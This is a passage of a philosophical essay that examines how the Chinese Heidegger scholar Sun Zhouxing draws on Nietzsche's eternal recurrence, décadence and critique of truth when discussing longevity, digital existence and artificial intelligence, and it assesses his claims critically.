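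The test also covers the past, which nobody can change. In "On Redemption", in Part Two, Zarathustra says that the will suffers most from "it was", because it cannot will backwards. A university lecture on Zarathustra, *Eternal recurrence of the same*, starts from the problem that the will wants to create but its past keeps limiting what it can do. Accepting recurrence means wanting even that past again.

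### Sun's circular time

Direct statements by Sun about eternal recurrence are hard to find, and the clearest account of his view is a second-hand one in *Interpreting Heidegger in China* (Wang and Wang 2026). It summarizes his book on the Anthropocene, where he argues that the philosophy of the future grows out of a change in how people experience time and space. He holds that the linear experience of time has dissolved since the middle of the nineteenth century, along with the belief in scientific progress that belonged to it. He replaces it with "circular time" (圆性时间), which he pairs with "concrete space" (实性空间). Wang and Wang trace circular time to Nietzsche's eternal recurrence and to Heidegger's early concept of the future and later concept of "time-space".

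Sun opposes circular time to the linear time of science. Wang and Wang do not mention the linear time of religion, which runs from creation to judgement, or connect circular time with the moment. Sun certainly knows this connection, because he translated Heidegger's *Nietzsche*, in which Heidegger interprets recurrence through the "eternity of the moment", the subject of *瞬間的永恆* (2016). But the claim that Sun sets a circular time centred on the moment against both science and religion is a reconstruction of his position.

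Sun's phrase resembles what the dwarf says at the gateway, but the dwarf is talking about time itself and Sun about how people experience it, so Zarathustra's rebuke of the dwarf need not apply to Sun. It is doubtful whether that experience changed when Sun says it did. In section 4 of *The Antichrist*, Nietzsche attacks progress as a modern and therefore false idea, which he would hardly have bothered to do in 1888 if people had stopped believing in it. Sun's own forecast is also linear, since the natural human gives way to the technological human and nothing in his account suggests that the natural human will return.

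The word for recurrence in 永恒轮回 (eternal recurrence) is 轮回, the ordinary Buddhist term for the cycle of rebirth. In that cycle a being returns in a different form according to its deeds and can hope to escape, whereas Nietzsche's demon describes the same life repeated with no escape. Nietzsche himself invited the comparison when he called recurrence the "European form of Buddhism" in the Lenzerheide sketch, but a Chinese reader has to remove the hope of release from 轮回 to understand his idea.

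Sun links a new sense of time with technology. In the interview with the media outlet Yitiao (一条) that 新浪网 reposted, he said that digital existence has left behind natural humans' habits of perception, and that its view of time, its logic and its idea of truth already differ from theirs. He did not say in the interview that digital time is circular.

### Deathlessness, long life and boredom

Sun uses several Chinese words with different meanings when he discusses longer lives. His strongest claim is that if AI made humans deathless, they would in effect have died out. This claim concerns 不死, which means not dying at all. Jiang reported it soon after the book on the Anthropocene came out in late 2020, paraphrasing it in one sentence next to Stephen Hawking's prediction that robots will finish humanity within a century. Jiang gives no reason for the claim. A likely reason is that Sun's idea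 of the natural human includes birth and death, so beings who no longer die would be our successors rather than us.

He is less certain about 长生, long life, a word that in Daoist tradition also suggests immortality. He told Yitiao that gene editing might make it possible but might also do uncontrollable damage to the human gene pool, and he asked himself whether he was for or against it. He paired this question with whether to replace his phone after two or three years, and said such questions often leave people at a loss.

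By November 2026 Sun was treating longer life as something to plan for. He told Su that the core of future philosophy and art is planning long lives (长寿, the everyday word for longevity), inventing new kinds of happiness and meeting spiritual needs. Su's article sums this up as an "age of long life and boredom" (长生无聊时代), but the phrase does not appear in Sun's printed answers. Sun also plans to write on philosophical counselling and therapy, because so many people now have mental troubles.

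Chiodo (2026), in *Technology defeating death*, describes how Western research, funded by a growing number of millionaires, increasingly treats ageing and death as engineering problems that people can and even must solve. Sun asks what people would do with the extra years once they had them. May, in *Silicon Valley's quest for immortality is a mistake*, thinks they would find nothing to do with an endless life, which would be shapeless, aimless and boring.

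The classic version of this argument is Bernard Williams's essay on the Makropulos case (1973), named after a play by Karel Čapek. The play's heroine takes an elixir and stays 42 for three hundred years, until everything that could happen to a woman of her character has happened to her. Williams concludes that an immortal either runs out of the desires that give a reason to go on, or changes so much that they are no longer the same person. John Martin Fischer replied that some pleasures, such as music or good food, stay enjoyable if they are spaced far enough apart. This seems right about many pleasures, but it is less convincing about projects, because people finish them.

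### Can a life without an end return?

Sun does not mention recurrence when he talks to Su about long life, so the link that follows is a reconstruction.

Eternal recurrence can in principle apply to a life of three hundred years, since that life still ends and a person can want it again or not. Recurrence would not make the life more boring, because boredom comes from remembering earlier repetitions within one life, and nobody remembers a previous recurrence. But any boredom already in the life would return with it. Someone who spent two centuries passing the time would therefore have more boredom to accept if they told Nietzsche's demon that they wanted their life again.

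Suppose next that medicine stops ageing, so that people die only by accident, at no predictable age. In Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927), the future is the set of possibilities a person lives towards, and death is the one that no one can get past. A person grasps their life as a whole only by facing death. If Sun's circular time rests partly on this concept of the future, it loses some of its support as death becomes more distant.

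Nietzsche's test does not depend on death in this way. The demon arrives in the middle of a life and speaks of it "as you now live it and have lived it", so the listener has to answer without knowing how that life will end. Near the end of Part Four, Zarathustra says that anyone who has said yes to one joy has also said yes to all the pain, because all things are linked. A person can therefore affirm the whole by affirming one moment and everything that led to it. Someone who does not age still has a finite past at every moment, and can do this as well as anyone. But they will find it easier to put off, because they can always expect to have time later.

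The test does not work for a truly endless life. Every future moment is a finite number of years away and so falls within that life, which leaves no time for it to happen again. The exception is a mind that runs as a closed program with limited memory, which would eventually loop. If it remembered the earlier rounds, they would not be identical, and if it did not, it would have a finite life that repeats, as the demon describes, and would gain no new experiences by living for ever.

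Recurrence can therefore help with Sun's planning of long lives, but it won't supply the new kinds of happiness he is looking for, since it only tests the kinds people already have. Nietzsche does give advice on how long to live in "On Free Death", in Part One, where Zarathustra complains that many people die too late and teaches them to die at the right time. For someone with a goal and an heir, that is the time that serves both. A plan for long lives that followed this advice would have to include a reason to end them.

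Wang and Wang compare Sun with Zhang Xianglong (张祥龙), another of the first Chinese scholars of Heidegger, who also rejected linear time but found circular time in the family. Parents love their children, children honour their parents, and each generation takes the place of the one before. The relationship between parent and child returns, rather than an identical life, so Zhang's cycle does not need Nietzsche's proof. But it depends on people making room for their successors. If nobody died, people would eventually have to stop having children, and there would be no next generation to take over.

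## What Sun takes from Nietzsche when he speaks about AI

Sun's forecasts about AI became much bolder between 2021 and 2026, though he only occasionally refers to Nietzsche in them. In early 2021, Jiang reported Sun's view that AI was still weak, meaning that each system performed particular tasks. Sun thought strong AI, with abilities as general as a person's, was a long way off, and superintelligence further still. In a November 2026 interview, he told Su that AI would surpass humans in both body and intellect unless people decided to stop it. The same day, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, worked out with the company's model Claude.

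In Jiang's article, Sun cites Henry Kissinger's essay "How the Enlightenment Ends" (2018), which warns that AI may change how people think and what they value while achieving the goals they set for it. Even a weak system can do this, so Sun's worry about values does not depend on AI being powerful.

The most alarming forecast from these years is that robots will end humanity within a century, which Sun attributes to Stephen Hawking. In a later interview, Sun gives the date as about 2100. But in his best-known remark on the subject, made to the BBC in 2014, Hawking said only that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" and gave no date, so the dated forecast is best treated as Sun's own.

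### Digital existence and décadence

Sun connects AI with Nietzsche most directly in the interview that 新浪网 reposted in July 2026. The date of the original is uncertain, but its introduction contains another sign that it comes from 2024. It mentions a McKinsey report from "last year" about automating 60 to 70 percent of work, which sounds like one the firm published in June 2023.

Sun predicts that natural human powers will sink into décadence as "digital existence" (数字存在) begins. He thinks of AI mainly as a system of computation and algorithms, rather than as humanoid robots, and says people entered this system long ago through their computers and phones. He estimates that the phone takes up a third of daily life. His figures for time online, 0.01 percent in 1981 (his second year at university) and more than 60 percent in 2024, are less believable. The first comes to about nine seconds a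 day, when hardly anyone had a network to use, and the second to more than fourteen hours, unless he means waking time.

The idea of a double life, embodied and digital, probably owes more to Heidegger than to Nietzsche. Wang and Wang trace Sun's interest in such dualities to his doctoral dissertation and find their basis in Heidegger's thought.

Nietzsche used the French word *décadence* and took the idea partly from the critic Paul Bourget. In section 7 of *The Case of Wagner* (1888), he describes a decadent style as one in which the word breaks out of the sentence and the sentence out of the page, until the whole is no longer a whole. He thought people could fall apart in the same way, when their drives stop working together and they start to want what harms them. In section 6 of *The Antichrist*, he calls an animal, a species or an individual corrupt when it loses its instincts and prefers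 what is bad for it. He adds that life declines wherever the will to power is lacking.

Sun's use of the term fits this last remark, because he is talking about a loss of power. He also gives a good example of the loss of instinct, although he does not present it as one. He says he tells children to stay off their phones but cannot control how long he spends on his own phone.

Sun thinks phones and algorithms weaken people, but Nietzsche would have disagreed about the cause. In *Twilight of the Idols*, under "The Four Great Errors", he rejects the common belief that vice and luxury ruin a people. He thinks a people that is already degenerating needs vice and luxury, because the exhausted want ever stronger stimulation. By this reasoning, people reach for their phones because they are already tired. Both may happen at once, but if Nietzsche is right, taking the phones away would not cure the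 exhaustion.

Sun's advice that people adapt to a "plural, fragmented new world" raises a further difficulty, because Nietzsche, following Bourget, treats fragmentation as the symptom of décadence. In a note from spring 1888 (14[75]), in a volume Sun translated, Nietzsche says that decay is a necessary consequence of life and not something to condemn in itself. This allows Sun to call the present decadent without demanding a return to an earlier state, but it does not make adapting to décadence a good idea.

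### The invention of absolute truth

In the 1998 film *The Truman Show*, a man discovers that his town is a television set. When the interviewer asks whether AI-generated images will turn life into a giant *Truman Show*, Sun replies that people were living in one before AI and that their absolute truth was already a fiction. Truman finally walked out of the set, but Sun doubts that natural humans will get out of theirs.

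The claim about absolute truth is close to Nietzsche, who in his early essay "On Truth and Lies in a Nonmoral Sense" (1873) calls truths illusions that people have forgotten are illusions. But the film illustrates the claim badly, because Truman's town is false only in contrast to the real world outside the studio wall, and Nietzsche wanted to abolish the contrast between a real world and a false one.

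Sun also says that people who apply the rules of the old world to the new one no longer know what is true and what is false. This confuses the question of whether something is genuine with the question of whether there is a true world behind the senses. Someone can find out whether a camera recorded the event shown in a video without believing in such a world. Nietzsche would not have objected, since he says in *Twilight of the Idols* that people have science only as far as they accept the testimony of their senses.

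### What AI cannot take over

At the Fudan conference in summer 2026, Sun attributed the decline of human powers to "cognitive outsourcing" (认知外包). According to a short report that 新浪网 reposted on 8 July, this outsourcing greatly extends what people can do but risks shrinking their brains. People may plausibly get worse at reading and writing when machines do both for them, but it would take brain scans to show that their brains shrink. Sun asks people to keep questioning, imagining and sensing what is coming, and calls art and philosophy humanity's last refuge.

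Sun bases his argument that such a refuge exists on Nicolelis's distinction between Shannon information, which comes in countable bits, and the Gödel information of living bodies. According to Wenhui Bao's account of the lecture, Gödel information comes from lived experience, and Sun's examples include all non-technical knowledge as well as art and philosophy. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic and has rules a machine could check leaves some true statements unprovable. Nicolelis concludes that living brains can do things that no digital computer can.

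Gödel's theorem does not show this. To recognize that a system's unprovable statement is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent, and people often don't know that either.

The appeal to continuous processes is not decisive, because Claude Shannon's theory covers continuous signals too. His paper of 1948, which Sun counts among the beginnings of digital civilization, gives a limit for a channel with random noise:

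C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the most bits per second the channel can carry reliably, B is its bandwidth, and S and N are the power of the signal and the noise. With a bandwidth of 100 hertz and a signal fifteen times as powerful as the noise, the limit is 400 bits per second. Noise hides any finer detail in the signal. Nerve cells are noisy, so a digital copy might keep every difference that one part of a brain can reliably pass on to another. Nicolelis's own experiments, in which monkeys controlled robotic arms through electrodes in their brains, depended on turning nerve signals into numbers.

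Experience itself gives Sun a better defence, since a computer could store every measurement of a toothache without being in pain. He moves towards this view in the November interview with Su, where he says that AI still cannot replace human emotion, life experience and embodied memory. Sun could draw on Nietzsche here. In "On the Despisers of the Body", Zarathustra calls the body a "great reason" and the mind its small tool, so a machine that took over only the mind would leave out most of the person. But this argument protects living people better than artists' work, which reaches the public as images, words and sounds that machines can also produce.

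Such a refuge is compatible with Sun's statement that technology is humanity's settled fate, because technology could spread everywhere and still fail to reach something in the people who use it. It is harder to see how people could "decide" to stop a fate, as Sun told Su they might. Heidegger says in *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954) that the history that brings about modern technology is not a fate that compels anyone. Nietzsche offers a different answer in section 61 of *The Wanderer and His Shadow*, where he criticizes the belief that human beings and fate are separate and that fate always wins. He says every person is a piece of fate. On this view, a decision to stop AI or to let it continue would be as much a part of fate as the technology itself. Sun does not use this argument, but it would remove the contradiction.

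### Is generative AI alive?

Sun made larger claims for AI in November than in July. He told Su that it is now wrong to think, as people used to, that AI can only recombine and improve existing material. In his view, generation produces variation and chance, so in this respect AI is a "living body" (活体) that can surprise us. He added that if surprising change counts as art, AI is already making art.

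In July, however, he had counted art as Gödel information, which digital machines cannot hold. He can keep both statements only if "art" means a surprising result in one and a lived activity in the other. The painter Sun Yao, whom Su interviewed alongside him, describes the activity when he speaks of struggling with the canvas. Sun Zhouxing plans to exhibit paintings by humans and by AI without saying who made which. That would be a good test of the results, but visitors could not tell from the paintings what making them was like.

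His example of algorithms that might create life also counts against the July argument. In the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, each square of a grid is either live or dead. A square will be live in the next step if it has exactly three live neighbours, or if it is already live and has two. Otherwise it will be dead. Some patterns move, collide and build copies of themselves. The game can surprise people even though it is wholly digital, involves no continuous process and leaves nothing to chance, since the starting pattern fixes everything that follows.

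In section 13 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche says that a living thing wants above all to discharge its strength. Producing unexpected results would not be enough to make an AI system alive in this sense, since dice do that too. Sun would have to show that the system strives for something of its own.

Sun then turns to consciousness, using the example of the program AlphaGo's 37th move in a game of Go it won against Lee Sedol in 2016. He cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who took this move as evidence that AI can have creativity and intuition, and adds that nobody could explain it if AI had no consciousness. But the move can be explained without consciousness. AlphaGo had learned from human games and from playing against itself, and it searched ahead for moves likely to win. It estimated the chance that a human would play this move at about one in ten thousand, but played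 it because the search favoured it.

Nietzsche had already separated intelligence from consciousness. In section 354 of *The Gay Science* he argues that people could think, feel, will and remember without any of it becoming conscious, and that consciousness developed only because they needed to communicate. He would therefore have accepted that an unconscious player could make a brilliant move. Sun is less sure of his conclusion than he sounds when he argues for it. He tells Su that he has not worked this out, and that people may have no right to judge something tens of thousands of times more powerful than they are.

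### What Sun recommends

In the 新浪网 interview, Sun advises individuals both to let things be and to stay open, which includes putting up with contradictions. Heidegger had recommended letting-be together with "openness to the mystery" in a 1955 speech, and Sun turns this into everyday advice about not wanting too much too quickly. Nietzsche comes closest to this in *Twilight of the Idols*, but he is stricter. He wants schools to teach people to see, which means letting things come to them and not reacting at once to every stimulus. For people who cannot put down their phones, learning this is probably more useful than being told to relax.

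Sun's call for every citizen to join the debate on technology has a Marxist background rather than a Nietzschean one. He says technology has become part of "universal intercourse" (普遍交往), a phrase Chinese readers know from Marx and Engels.

In the November interview, Sun does not believe the technology leaders who promise new jobs, because he thinks AI will replace human labour more completely than steam or electricity did. In his view, society will then have to organize leisure for everyone, support people without work and redistribute wealth, and he mentions welfare states as a model. He could have quoted section 285 of *The Wanderer and His Shadow* in support. Nietzsche usually attacked socialists, but there he proposes taking the trades that build up great fortunes, above all finance, out of private hands.

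He also wants to change how machines and people handle uncertainty. He says that binary thinking allows only yes and no, and that civilization should move to a ternary system with room for "I don't know". In section 2 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, Nietzsche similarly calls the belief in opposite values the basic faith of metaphysicians. The proposal would change computing less than Sun hopes. Soviet engineers built a ternary computer in 1958 that was as digital as any other, and an ordinary computer can store three values in two bits.

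Finally, Sun gives art and philosophy the task of designing ideas (观念设计). He says artists can no longer compete with AI in skill, so they should ask whether they have a great idea that moves people. He takes this from the conceptual artist Joseph Kosuth and from Joseph Beuys, who wanted art to change society. His example is a performance before the 2017 G20 summit in Hamburg, in which about a thousand people covered in clay walked through the city like zombies. Designing ideas also resembles Nietzsche's demand in section 211 of *Beyond Good and Evil* that philosophers create values.

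But Nietzsche thought ideas and skill were harder to separate in art. In section 163 of *Human, All Too Human* (1878), he says that great artists had the seriousness of good craftsmen, who learn to make the parts properly before they attempt a large whole. Sun partly agrees. He admits to Su that trained artists may have an advantage in sensibility, complains that people are losing their manual skills, and expects handicraft to revive within five to ten years.
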